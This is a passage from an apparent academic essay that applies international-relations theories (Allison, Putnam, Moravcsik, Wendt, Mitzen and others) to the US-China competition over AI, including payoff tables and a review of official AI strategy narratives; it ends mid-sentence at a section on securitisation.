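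For AI policy more widely, Model II suggests that governments will handle new technology with their existing procedures. An export office that has long licensed weapons parts would license chips in much the same way, and an army would first buy AI for jobs it already does, even if a fresh calculation favoured something else. Model III suggests that a policy may be a compromise that serves no official's aims well, and that it may change when different officials are involved. A unitary model would predict neither unless the country's situation or goals had changed.

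These models require detailed evidence of who wanted what and who gave way, which is rarely available for secret AI programmes. With enough players, almost any outcome can also be explained as a bargain after the event. Allison's own case, the Cuban Missile Crisis, remains in dispute. The historian Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the original.

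### Negotiating at two tables

A leader who negotiates abroad also has to satisfy people at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as playing at two tables, with foreign leaders at one and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's political advisers at the other.

His main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, at which West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Putnam found that each government, though it appeared to be giving way to the others, contained a powerful minority that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but posed as reluctant to the end. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. Putnam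 judges that the policies would very probably not have gone ahead without the summit, and that foreign pressure would have failed without allies inside each government.

By the same logic, a Chinese demand for looser chip rules has a better chance if some American officials already want to sell, and an American demand for stricter testing of AI models would help any officials in Beijing who favour it. Either demand could succeed without anyone changing how they rank outcomes. Putnam makes the same point about deals that link issues. A president who accepts an unpopular measure at home in return for export jobs can gain votes for the measure, because the deal offers voters something that domestic politics alone could not.

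Putnam calls the set of deals that a country's domestic constituencies would accept its "win-set". Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Constituencies can accept or reject a deal without a vote. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty, and a trade union can make an austerity programme fail by refusing to cooperate. Where a formal vote is required, a minority may be able to block a deal, as in the United States, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty.

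The arms-race models in the previous section include only one kind of broken promise, in which a government reneges because it expects to gain more by racing. Putnam calls this voluntary defection, and distinguishes it from involuntary defection, in which a leader who means to keep a promise cannot get it carried out at home. Congress, for example, refused to ratify a change in customs rules that American negotiators had agreed to in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. A president who promised to pause AI development might likewise be blocked by Congress, the courts or AI companies. The threat of retaliation can deter voluntary defection, but it does little to help a government that is unable to comply. Because a leader can pretend to be unable, the other side may not know which kind of defection it is facing.

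Weakness at home can also be an advantage in negotiation. During talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The range of deals that could win approval at home is called the win-set. A smaller win-set makes it harder to pressure a negotiator into concessions, but if it is too small, no deal is possible.

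A divided country is sometimes easier to deal with than a united one. Putnam's numerical example can be applied to two imaginary AI deals, one that provides for inspection of data centres and one that relaxes chip rules in exchange for minerals. Suppose that 45 per cent of a country's constituents like the inspection deal but would rather have no agreement than the minerals deal. Another 45 per cent like the minerals deal but would rather have no agreement than inspections. The remaining 10 per cent prefer the minerals deal but would accept either. Each deal would then have 55 per cent support against no agreement. If 90 per cent held the first group's view, a negotiator could get only the inspection deal approved. A unitary model gives the country a single ranking, so it cannot represent this difference.

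Putnam begins by assuming that the negotiator has no aims of his own and only wants a deal that constituents will accept, though he later relaxes this. The assumption suits an elected leader with a fragile majority better than one who cares about a personal legacy. In *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, Milne (2011) also used archives on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's theory as an account of how those talks worked.

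### Whom the government serves

Allison and Putnam mostly assume that decision-makers want different things. Moravcsik focuses more on where those preferences come from and which of them reach the government. He calls representative institutions a "transmission belt" between society and the state. In his account, a state's preferences depend on its people's identities and values, on who gains and loses from cross-border business, and on which groups the political system favours. Groups that can emigrate, refuse to comply or move their assets elsewhere can also constrain a government, even without elections.

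Moravcsik assumes that people are on average cautious and defend what they already have more strongly than they pursue new gains. A company with large sales to China should therefore fight a chip ban harder than one that only hopes to sell there, even if the same amount is at stake for both. He also expects more conflict where powerful groups can shift losses onto others. If the companies that gain from a race have strong influence over the government, and the public would suffer most from an accident, the government may take risks that most citizens would reject. A unitary model leaves this out because it counts only the nation's total gains and losses.

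He also disagrees with realists about power. He argues that how far a state will go depends chiefly on how much the groups behind it care about the issue, and he cites Vietnam and Afghanistan as cases in which the weaker side's determination made up for its lack of means. If he is right, two countries with equal numbers of chips and engineers might put very different amounts of effort into AI. But the claim is hard to test because analysts tend to infer determination from the effort it is supposed to explain.

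*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) starts from the leader's wish to stay in office. It calls the people who have a say in choosing the leader the "selectorate", and the smallest group whose support the leader needs the "winning coalition". In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a single-party state it is the people whose positions, such as party membership, let them aspire to choose and remove leaders.

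In their example, a leader has $1,000, which she can spend on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country or divide among her supporters. If she needs 10 supporters, she can pay them $100 each, and they will prefer the payment. If she needs 100, she can pay them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. If she needs 50, the two options are worth the same to them. Leaders with large coalitions should therefore put more effort into policies that benefit everyone, and leaders with small ones into rewards for particular people.

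AI offers plenty of both public and private goods. Protection against a disastrous accident benefits everyone, whereas a government can direct contracts, cheap computing power and export licences to named supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use defence procurement as an example, since a contract can go to the best bidder or to a crony regardless of quality. The theory predicts that two governments with the same resources and the same rival will spend their AI budgets differently if one needs a larger coalition, whereas a model based only on the rivalry predicts the same spending.

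*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), by the same four scholars, argues that democratic leaders are more inclined than autocrats to put extra resources into a war. If American leaders came to see superintelligence as a contest they could lose office over, the argument would suggest an unusually intense effort from the United States. Applying it to AI is a large extrapolation, because voters may not notice a defeat in AI until much later. The 2002 model also makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that all members of the selectorate have the same tastes for public and private goods.

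### The case for treating a state as one

All four accounts add detail, and a model that includes every ministry can be made to explain nearly anything. Allison himself accepts that treating a government as one actor is useful for many purposes and makes an unwieldy mass of activity manageable. The disagreement is about when this simplification misleads.

Foreign policy is often more centralised than other policy. Moravcsik grants that in many traditional areas officials coordinate closely and "politics stops at the water's edge". Allison calls the missile crisis the best possible case for the unitary model, because a small group made the decisions while the whole nation was under threat. A decision to sabotage a rival's AI project would probably be made in a similar way, whereas rules on chip exports take many months and involve several agencies. But the unitary assumption often fails even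 in crises. Putnam reports that Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing started from it but found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the crises they studied. They concluded that understanding the internal bargaining significantly improved predictions.

A divided government may also behave as if it were united. Moravcsik cites Christopher Achen's work as an example of formal theory that sets out when analysts can treat such a state as one rational actor. A simple case is a government whose factions line up on a single scale, with the median faction's position prevailing. A single-actor model then gives the right answer, but the preferences in it are the median faction's, and they will change when the median does.

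A bolder defence, associated with the economist Milton Friedman, is that an assumption need not be true if its predictions are accurate. Krolikowski (2008), in *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism*, notes that theorists who treat states as persons often rely on this argument, and is sceptical of their approach. But a unitary model and a divided one both predict that a government will restrict sales to a feared rival. Their predictions differ when policy reverses even though nothing has changed abroad, so only cases of that kind can vindicate the simpler model.

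*Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* (1998), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two definitions of when an explanation needs domestic politics. On the narrower one, it does only if a state does something that a rational unitary actor in its position would not do. On the broader one, it does whenever features of particular states, other than their relative power, help to explain what happens. If Washington raced because a few companies profited, even though the country as a whole would have done better by holding back, the explanation would need domestic politics on either definition. If China and the United States valued a lead in AI differently because of their political systems, and each acted sensibly on its own values, the explanation would need domestic politics only on the broader one. Evidence that lobbies or parties shaped a government's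 aims is therefore not enough to refute the narrower unitary model. A critic would have to show conduct that no single stable ranking could justify, such as going round the cycle above.

Some philosophers and theorists go further and argue that groups really are agents. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a problem that resembles the voting cycle but concerns judgements. Suppose three officials must decide whether to ban chip exports, and agree to do so only if the ban would slow the rival and slowing the rival is worth the lost sales.

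| | Would it slow the rival? | Is that worth the lost sales? | Ban exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Taken together, the majority's answers are inconsistent. The officials can avoid this by voting on the two reasons and accepting what follows from them, but they then adopt a ban that two of the three oppose. List and Pettit argue that a group which keeps its judgements consistent in a way like this, and acts on them, is an agent in its own right, because its views cannot simply be inferred from those of its members.

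This supports the unitary model only for governments that have such procedures and follow them. It also gives no reason to think that a group's aims are stable or exist before it deals with other groups.

*The State as Person in International Theory* (Wendt, 2004) treats "actor" and "person" as synonyms, because the qualities scholars routinely give to states, such as beliefs and interests, are those of persons. According to *Beware of organicism* (Neumann, 2004), Wendt holds that states are "purposive actors with a sense of Self" and that this self has the structure of a narrative. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, questions whether any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes, and argues that such a state would be suspect if it did exist.

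### Does one-party rule make China a better fit?

China has no opposition party that can win an election and no court that can overturn the leadership's decisions, so modelling "Beijing" as one actor seems more plausible than modelling "Washington" as one. The theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports this view. Supporters who desert a leader risk being left out of the next leader's coalition. If a leader needs 10 supporters and can choose them from 100 people, a deserter has a 1 in 10 chance of a place under the successor. If the leader can choose from 10,000 people, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Where a party has many members and its leader needs the support of only a few, those few are likely to be loyal, and the leader has more freedom to follow his own judgement.

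If power in China were concentrated in one leader, the country would resemble one person, but its aims would be the leader's. A model that gave China the aims of a nation seeking security would be wrong wherever those aims differed from his wish to keep power. He may also need the approval of a small coalition, and Putnam's example of the Japanese military shows that approval can matter without democracy. China specialists have used the term "fragmented authoritarianism", from the work of Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg in the 1980s, for a system in which ministries and provinces bargain over policy beneath a powerful centre.

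Recent research on Chinese technology offers evidence both for and against treating the state as one actor. In a conference paper summarised in the British International Studies Association's *US-China Tech Race* (2025), To and Lee argue that China's drive for self-reliance in semiconductors began before Xi took power, which suggests an aim that outlasts individual leaders. But they find that mismatches between state policy and the needs of industry have hampered China's efforts to train and recruit chip specialists. A state with one purpose can still have organisations that work against it, as we would expect from Allison's Model II.

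Yang emphasises the influence of Chinese stakeholders outside the government on the national AI agenda before 2017, and attributes China's later ambition to lead global AI governance to a change of focus within the dominant coalitions. Zhang and Qiao-Franco, by contrast, find that China's diplomacy on controlling nuclear weapons and military AI has remained remarkably consistent despite great geopolitical changes, guided by a realist and state-centred outlook. These are brief summaries, and none of the papers set out to test the unitary model. Still, the findings fit the idea that the model works better for arms control, which probably involves fewer organisations, than for industrial policy, which involves ministries, local governments and companies.

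Secrecy makes it harder to compare how unified the American and Chinese governments are. American officials argue in hearings and in the press, while Chinese officials rarely disagree in public, so China's government may look more unified than it is.

### When companies build the systems

In the arms-race models, a government chooses whether to race. But private companies in both countries train most of the leading AI systems, and governments influence them through subsidies, contracts, licences and law. *Racing to the Precipice* models competing teams, so it describes rival laboratories more directly than rival nations. Companies that fear one another could start a race even if neither government wanted one.

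A company's payoffs also differ from a country's. By the formula in the previous section, a nation that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good should race against a restrained rival only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. A company can lose only what it owns. If its owners consider that loss about as bad as winning is good, their threshold is 50 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the company would race, although the nation, if it could choose as one actor, would hold back.

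The gap would be smaller if the owners counted the harm a catastrophe would do to them and their families. Making developers liable, as Tan proposes, would also narrow it, but a company can't pay more than it has. Conversely, a government afraid of falling behind may want to move faster than a company that worries about lawsuits and its reputation.

An analyst can still model a government as one actor by treating companies as part of its circumstances, which limit what it can do without changing what it wants. This works less well if companies help decide what the government wants, or if it softens its rules to stop them from moving their laboratories abroad. Wang, in one of the papers on the British panel, finds that Chinese and American technology companies act both as instruments of state policy and as agents with their own strategies.

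A government could also take over its leading laboratories, as a Manhattan Project for AI might require. It would then have much more direct control over whether the country raced, and its conduct could change sharply even if its aims stayed the same.

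## How national identity shapes what a state wants

*Racing to the Precipice* treats hostility between competitors as a number that the analyst picks. Constructivists try to explain where that hostility comes from. They argue that two governments become hostile or friendly through the way they treat each other, and that this changes what each one wants. In the process, each country develops a national identity, a widely held account of who the nation is, what role it plays and who its rivals are.

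### From a first meeting to a settled relationship

*Anarchy is what States Make of it* (Wendt, 1992) begins with two actors, "ego" and "alter", who have never met. Each wants to survive and has some means of fighting, but neither has an inborn drive or domestic pressure to conquer. Realists would probably advise both to assume the worst. Wendt replies that people could not live together if they always did this. They act on probabilities, and ego and alter have no basis for estimating these until one of them does something.

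Ego then makes a gesture, such as advancing, retreating or laying down its arms. Alter cannot see ego's reasons, so it infers them from the gesture and from what alter would mean by making the same gesture. Alter may be wrong, but it responds, and ego interprets the response in the same way. Both sides now have tentative expectations, which they revise with each exchange. After enough rounds, these expectations become stable ideas of who each party is.

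Wendt illustrates this with an imagined visit from aliens. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would treat them as a threat. If they came in one ship with what sounded like a message of peace, we would probably try to reassure them in return.

AlphaGo worked as a gesture of this kind in AI, though its makers may not have meant it as one. The Chinese military researchers who took it as a sign of American power could have seen it as the work of a London laboratory that happened to have an American owner.

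If two states keep doing things that the other finds threatening, both learn to expect threats and to look after only themselves. Realists regard this self-help as natural, but Wendt regards it as an institution, a stable set of identities and interests that states have built up and could in principle undo. A single aggressive state can start the process, because its neighbours must defend themselves or risk being harmed. How far the damage spreads depends on the neighbours' past relations. States that already regard an attack on one as an attack on all can resist together, which is harder for states that distrust one another.

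Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney objected in 1995 that Wendt neglects what the parties bring to their first meeting, as E-IR's *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* recounts. Cultures already have ideas about outsiders, which can lead them to treat a stranger as a thing or as a fellow human being. Wendt deliberately leaves domestic politics out of the first meeting to isolate the effect of interaction. The objection still matters for AI because American and Chinese officials had dealt with each other for decades before either government had an AI strategy, so they already had opinions of each other before either side made any gesture about AI.

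### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) describes three roles that states can settle into. Enemies do not accept each other's right to exist as free actors, so they recognise no limit on violence. Rivals accept that right but will use force over territory or behaviour. Friends settle their disputes without violence and act as a team against outside threats. Wendt sees these roles as part of the relationship between states and of the wider system, so they can outlast the states that hold them, as the presidency outlasts each president.

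A state that sees another as an enemy tends to plan for the worst case, watch relative strength closely and prepare to strike first. This makes it look like an enemy to the other side, which then does the same. Wendt stresses that once both sides act on the fear, each becomes a real danger to the other, whether or not the original fear was justified.

Wendt's best-known example, from 1995, is that five hundred British nuclear warheads alarm the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. He was criticising Waltz for defining the structure of world politics by how power is distributed among states. A theory that counted only warheads would wrongly predict that the British arsenal alarms the United States more.

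The example does not show that friendship changes what the United States wants. Suppose Washington measures the danger by multiplying the number of warheads by the chance that their owner would fire them at America. Five North Korean warheads are more alarming than 500 British ones if Washington thinks North Korea is more than a hundred times as likely as Britain to attack. A government whose only interest was survival could reason this way. Its beliefs about the two countries would differ, but its interest would be the same.

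To change the interest itself, the relationship has to affect how much each side cares about what happens to the other. Wendt distinguishes three possibilities. In a "competitive" system, one state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an "individualistic" system, it is indifferent to the other's fate. In a "cooperative" system, it treats the other's security as partly its own responsibility. He notes that economists might speak here of "interdependent utilities", which can be written as a formula. Let a government's payoff be its own result plus w times its rival's result. A negative w means hostility, zero means indifference and a positive w means friendship. With the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma in the section on arms-race models, a government's payoffs become:

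| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (w = −1) | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Indifferent (w = 0) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly (w = ½) | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

A government that gives no weight to its rival's payoff (w = 0) faces the original prisoner's dilemma and races. If w is above one third for both governments, each does better by holding back whatever the other does, so they don't need a treaty. If w falls to −1 for both, mutual restraint is worth no more to them than mutual racing, and they have nothing to gain from a treaty. Hostility can therefore remove the reason for a treaty as well as make promises hard to believe.

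The formula simplifies Wendt's account, in which friendly states come to include each other in the "self" whose interests they pursue, rather than only adding a share of each other's payoff to their own. But it does show what a changed interest would look like. The friendly government prefers joint restraint to racing alone, while the indifferent one prefers racing alone.

### When a role becomes an interest

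Wendt argues that "identities are the basis of interests". Professors, for example, have an interest in research because it is part of their role, and they will not get tenure if they ignore it. Similarly, a state with an identity as "leader of the free world" will see some situations as calling for action. Just after the Soviet collapse, Wendt observed that the United States and the former Soviet Union both seemed unsure of their interests after losing the enemy that had helped define them.

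A state can also play a role without believing in it. Wendt's 1999 book distinguishes three reasons for following a norm: others force the state to, the state benefits from doing so, or it accepts the norm as legitimate. Only the last changes what the state wants. For example, one government might obey a rule against letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons because it feared punishment, another because it would lose allies by breaking the rule, and a third because it thought no responsible power would do such a thing. All three would behave alike, but if the threat of punishment and the risk of losing allies disappeared, only the third would keep following the rule.

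Wendt accepts that a state that only wants to keep what it has may act "as if" it wanted conquest, because it faces an enemy and thinks any other course is too dangerous. A government that raced for superintelligence under such pressure would have changed only its strategy. Its interest would change if it came to see beating the other country as part of its national purpose.

Wendt argues from this that realists should be the ones who expect cultural change to be easy, which reverses a common view of the two schools. States that behave as enemies only because they are forced to can stop when the force does, but enmity is much harder to end once states have accepted it as part of who they are.

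He gives two reasons why roles resist change. A competitive system rewards states that compete and punishes those that don't. Governments also dislike uncertainty about who they are, and breaking commitments to allies and voters would hurt them. He expects resistance to depend on how much an identity matters to the state. In 1992 he expected Americans to defend their country's role as leader of the fight against communism more stubbornly than its role as a champion of human rights.

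### Other sources of identity

International organisations, as well as rivals, can shape what a state wants. Martha Finnemore argued in *National Interests in International Society* (1996) that these organisations teach states new goals. In one of her cases, countries with very different amounts of science set up offices to direct national science policy within a few decades. Finnemore traced this to promotion by UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. If governments had been responding to their own needs, those with many scientists should have acted first and those with hardly any should not have acted at all. She argued that having a science policy had become part of being a modern state.

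Her method has an advantage over most work on identity because she could compare what governments did with what an observer would have expected from their circumstances. The mismatch is evidence that the goal came from something other than those circumstances. But her cases mostly concern goals that do not threaten anyone, and UNESCO may teach a government to want a science ministry more easily than anyone could teach it to give up a military lead.

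Jutta Weldes's *Constructing National Interests* (1996) examined how officials inside the state understood the Cuban missile crisis, the case Allison had used to question the unitary model. American officials treated it as obvious that the national interest required removing the Soviet missiles. Weldes argued that it seemed obvious because of a familiar picture in which an expansionist, totalitarian Soviet Union was threatening a hemisphere under American protection. The Soviet and Cuban governments saw the missiles as protecting Cuba from another American-backed invasion like the Bay of Pigs in 1961.

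She described two ways officials make such a picture persuasive. They join ideas together so often that the connection seems natural, as with "Soviet" and "aggression". They also address their listeners as a "we", such as the free world, and people who identify with it tend to accept the interests that come with it. For AI, this suggests studying how officials came to connect the technology with words such as "race" and "leadership". The approach does not assume that a state thinks or feels, so it fits a divided government better than Wendt's ego and alter do.

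Mitzen (2006), in *Ontological Security in World Politics*, explains why a rivalry might last even when both sides would be safer without it. "Ontological security" means security of the self rather than the body. People need a stable sense of who they are to act, and they get it largely from routines with others. They can become attached to routines they never wanted. In one of Mitzen's examples, an aspiring actor waits tables while going to auditions. After ten years of being treated as a waiter, the big role seems less important to him, and being a waiter has become his identity.

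Mitzen argues that states, like people, need a stable sense of who they are, and that a long conflict can become part of a state's identity. Realists think that states want to escape an arms race but are too uncertain about each other to do so. Mitzen suggests that they may instead prefer a familiar conflict to an unpredictable peace. If so, better inspections would not be enough to end an AI race, because each government would also need an identity that did not depend on the rivalry. Mitzen thinks that governments vary in how rigidly they keep to their routines, and that joint reviews of the past, such as historians' panels on the Cold War, help them become more flexible.

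She refers to the Cold War and to relations between Israelis and Palestinians after the Oslo accords, but says these references do not test the theory. She treats the need for a stable self as constant, like the need for physical safety. Her account thus combines the fixed and contingent views. Every state always wants to be secure in its identity, and its past dealings determine which relationships give it that security.

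Later writers have disputed how far the idea extends. *States and ontological security* uses historical examples to argue that political bodies need ontological security only if they claim to be its main providers to their people. Research on the subject has grown quickly, but Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020) wrote in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics* that it seemed to have reached an impasse.

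### How governments describe the AI race

The most systematic evidence on identity and AI comes from *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, by the Germany-based political scientists Jakob Landwehr-Matlé, Kai Oppermann and Daniel Lambach. The paper compares 81 official documents that the United States, China and the European Union published between 2016 and mid-2023, and treats each power's documents as a story with a setting, characters and a plot.

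The team had piloted the method in *Narratives of Tech Wars* (Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann, 2023). They drafted a list of categories from earlier research. All three members then read the same three texts, compared results, revised the list and repeated the exercise with three more texts. For the setting, they recorded whether a text presented world politics as confrontational, competitive or cooperative, and whether it treated AI mainly as an opportunity or a danger. For the cast, they recorded the motives and conduct that a text attributed to the other two powers. For the plot, they recorded what the government wanted and how it planned to get it. They also interviewed experts to check their findings and fill gaps.

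The team found that all three governments present competition over AI as unavoidable, but give it different meanings:

| | How the documents portray the government's own role | How they portray the others | What they seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A leader under challenge | China as the main strategic competitor; Europe as a like-minded but difficult partner | To win the AI race, or at least not lose it |
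| China | A developing power on the way to "rejuvenation" | The United States, by implication, as the leader to overtake; the EU as a regulator and market | To be an AI superpower by 2030, without becoming isolated |
| European Union | One AI leader among several | The United States as competitor and partner; China as a "systemic rival" | To be competitive, with trustworthy AI as its trademark |

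In Wendt's terms, these stories mostly describe rivals, not enemies. The American story comes closer to enmity because it includes a threat to the "free and open" international order, but none of the three, as the team summarises them, centres on a power that denies another's right to exist. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues also find that the danger of confrontation is greatest over chips, data and computing power, particularly between the United States and China. It is lower over research and talent, while work on technical standards mixes rivalry with cooperation.

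They conclude that material interests alone do not explain the competition, because all three governments also treat AI leadership as a mark of status. Lambach and colleagues compared this with space flight, where earlier research described an informal "space club" of countries whose mastery of the technology gave them a say in the rules. A government that wanted status would want to be seen as a leader as well as to gain from the technology.

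The American finding is the clearest evidence here for an identity explanation. American documents connect leadership in AI with leadership of the world, so if the United States lost its lead in AI, it would no longer be the country they describe. That would not follow if its interest in AI were purely commercial. But the same documents also give military superiority as a reason for leading, which a realist would consider sufficient.

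The Chinese finding rests on more inference. In the pilot, the team analysed 15 Chinese documents and found almost no direct mention of the United States or the EU, so they had to work out from context whom phrases such as "major developed countries" referred to. Across these texts they found confrontational, competitive and cooperative settings, though economic competition predominated. Official documents may also leave out what a government does not want foreigners to read, such as its military plans.

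The documents also cannot show whether the stories shape policy or merely justify it. The pilot paper describes some researchers who see narratives as tools that governments use to win support and send signals abroad, and others who think narratives shape how officials understand the world and themselves. A speechwriter who wanted a larger budget and an official who believed that America must lead could write the same sentence. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers would need records of what officials said in private, or cases in which the story supported one policy but the government stood to gain more from another.

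In the July 2023 pilot paper, Lambach and colleagues also called the "AI arms race" a misnomer and forecast that the three powers were very unlikely to trap themselves in a security dilemma (a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe) based almost entirely on perceptions. They believed that official talk about AI was becoming more sober even as relations between Washington and Beijing worsened. If they were right, this counts against any simple claim that talk about AI determines the wider relationship, or the reverse.

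*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects American talk of an AI arms race with anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and with the "clash of civilisations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's idea that the main conflicts after the Cold War would follow cultural lines. The title refers to the "yellow peril", a phrase that Western writers used from the late nineteenth century to depict East Asian peoples as a menace to their civilisation. If the connection holds, American officials based their picture of China as an AI rival partly on inherited ideas, and not only on what China did with AI, as Inayatullah and Blaney would expect.

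An argument of this kind rests on interpreting language. It can show that present-day rhetoric resembles older rhetoric and that a ready-made image of China was available to anyone who wanted to use it, but it cannot by itself show how much that image influenced decisions. The Cold War suggests that a technological rivalry does not require such an image, because the United States competed just as fiercely with the Soviet Union, whose leaders were mostly European. The image might still affect how readily Americans believe the worst about China, or how they treat Chinese scientists. A researcher could measure that effect by showing people reports of an AI advance that differ only in the country responsible.

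### Can a state ever trust a good record?

Realists reply to Wendt that a state's friendly behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave later, so two states must each consider what the other might become, however many reassuring gestures they have exchanged. Dale Copeland, in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000), argued that Wendt gives too little weight to uncertainty about intentions, an uncertainty that Mearsheimer's argument also depends on.

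Wendt answered realists in 1995 that "possibility is not probability". He could not be certain he would be safe walking to class, but he still went. War between most pairs of states is possible but very unlikely, and he doubted that the balance of military power could explain the peace between Norway and Sweden or between the United States and Canada. In his 1999 book he added that attending to possibilities instead of probabilities is itself typical of states that see each other as enemies. On this view, realists are wrong to treat it as a general rule of prudence.

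The reply is weaker when a mistake would be catastrophic. In the coordination game from the section on arms-race models, a little suspicion is enough to start a race when a state does almost as well by racing alone as by joint restraint. Someone who believes in decisive advantage could therefore accept Wendt's point about probability and still refuse to hold back.

But high stakes do not make states fear everyone. British warheads could destroy American cities, yet Washington does not prepare for a British attack. This suggests that a relationship can make betrayal seem so unlikely that even enormous stakes do not matter. Copeland shows that such trust might turn out to be misplaced, but not that states are incapable of it. The United States and China do not trust each other in this way now, so his objection is more persuasive about how they behave today than about what they could become.

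### Explaining too much

A more damaging criticism is that identity can explain any outcome after the event. An analyst can cite the United States' view of itself as the world's leader to explain why it races, or to explain why it agrees to a pause, since leaders act responsibly. Wendt allows a state to have several identities at once, which makes it easy to find one that fits. Lake and Powell make a more general form of this criticism when they complain about too many unknowns.

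Wendt says constructivists do not make predictions, because the future depends on what actors do with the structures they have made. Yet he also endorses testing theories against evidence. The two positions are compatible only if constructivists specify in advance which identity matters most and what it rules out. His claim that Americans would defend their anticommunist identity more strongly than their human-rights identity meets this condition, because the reverse would have counted against it.

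He also turns the criticism on realists. He argues that when power alone fails to explain a case, they bring in nationalism, ideology, or a distinction between satisfied and ambitious states. These are all social factors, so realists who use them are borrowing from the theory they reject. This is a fair criticism of some realists, but it does not make constructivist explanations any easier to test.

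### Rational models of changing interests

Constructivists often claim that rational-choice theory cannot explain changing interests. Wendt qualified this claim in a footnote to his 1992 article, citing work by rational-choice theorists on how preferences form, though he thought they had gone beyond the usual limits of their approach. In *Rationalism v. Constructivism* (2002), he and James Fearon argued that scholars had exaggerated the conflict between the schools, and recommended treating each as a tool for asking certain questions. A rational-choice model may take some preferences as given and derive others, and a constructivist may study how rational people pursue the goals their society has taught them.

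The formula above shows how this could work. Suppose that two indifferent governments restrain themselves because each fears retaliation, and that each year of joint restraint raises w by 0.05. In the seventh year w passes one third, and from then on both would hold back even without the threat of retaliation. The governments behave rationally throughout, but their interests come partly from their dealings with each other. If each year of racing lowered w instead, two governments that started out indifferent would have less and less to gain from a treaty.

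Wendt described the same process without quantifying it when he suggested that forty years of cooperation might have given Western European states a shared identity that would outlast the Soviet threat. Under a model that fixed their interests in 1950, that cooperation would weaken when the threat ended.

Such models remove an objection in principle to contingent interests, but they cannot show what makes w change or by how much, which has to be learned from evidence. The answer may also differ between issues, so that two countries grow more trusting of each other over nuclear weapons while growing more hostile over chips.

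### Telling identity from power

Many cases that seem to support an explanation based on identity also fit one based on power, and the reverse. Wendt's main example of a changed identity is Mikhail Gorbachev, who gave up the Leninist belief that capitalist and socialist states must be in conflict and recognised that Soviet conduct had helped to sustain the Cold War. But the Soviet Union was falling behind the West economically and technologically, which Wendt lists as one reason the old beliefs broke down. A realist can say that the Soviet Union cut its commitments because it was weakening. Wendt replies that another leader might have responded to the same decline with aggression. He also accepts Mearsheimer's point that Soviet nuclear weapons gave Gorbachev a margin of safety. Because power and identity changed together, the case cannot show how much each contributed.

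Better evidence would come from cases in which only one of them changed, or in which they pointed in opposite directions:

| Observation | If power explains it | If identity explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival falls far behind in AI and cannot catch up | The leader relaxes, since the threat has shrunk | The leader keeps racing, or finds a new rival |
| Relations become friendly but capabilities stay the same | Little changes in AI policy | Limits on the other's access to AI loosen |
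| A government can choose between a secret capability and a public "first" of less practical use | It prefers the secret capability | It prefers the public "first", if leading is a matter of status |
| A rule of restraint stays in place after the threat behind it goes | The government drops the rule when breaking it pays | The government keeps the rule, at some cost |

Something other than identity could explain the result of each comparison. A government might keep racing against a beaten rival because its AI companies profit from the race, which is a matter of domestic politics. A government might relax when relations improve because it thinks an attack is less likely, in which case its beliefs have changed but its interest has not. A realist could also argue that a shared threat caused the friendlier relations, so power was behind the change.

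A rule of restraint that a state keeps after enforcement ends is the most telling of the four observations. If inspectors leave, the rival is too weak to retaliate and breaking the rule would bring a real advantage, then fear and profit both give a government reason to break it. A government that still kept the rule would be showing that it wanted something other than power.

Researchers would also need to measure identity separately from the behaviour they want to explain. They could code a government's documents first, write down what the described identity implies, and only then look at its later decisions. The 81 documents end in mid-2023, so they could be the starting point for this test. A government that describes itself as the leader, and China as the main challenger, should be reluctant to sell China the chips its lead depends on, even when its own companies would gain from the sale.

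## How nationalist framing enters AI policy, and who promotes it

National identity can affect a decision about AI only if someone connects the two. Senators deciding whether companies must test AI models before release could treat this as a question of consumer safety, of competition between large and small firms, or of whether the United States will lose its lead to China. The last is a nationalist frame, which presents an AI policy choice as a matter of the nation's standing or survival against a rival.

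Nationalist framing might change a senator's beliefs, for example by persuading her that testing would make the country lose its lead, without changing how she ranks outcomes. It might change her ranking by making her care more about the lead and less about accidents. Or it might do neither and give her a respectable reason for something she already wanted to do. Her speech and vote could be the same in all three cases.

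### How an issue becomes a security threat

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It can be read as a sequence:

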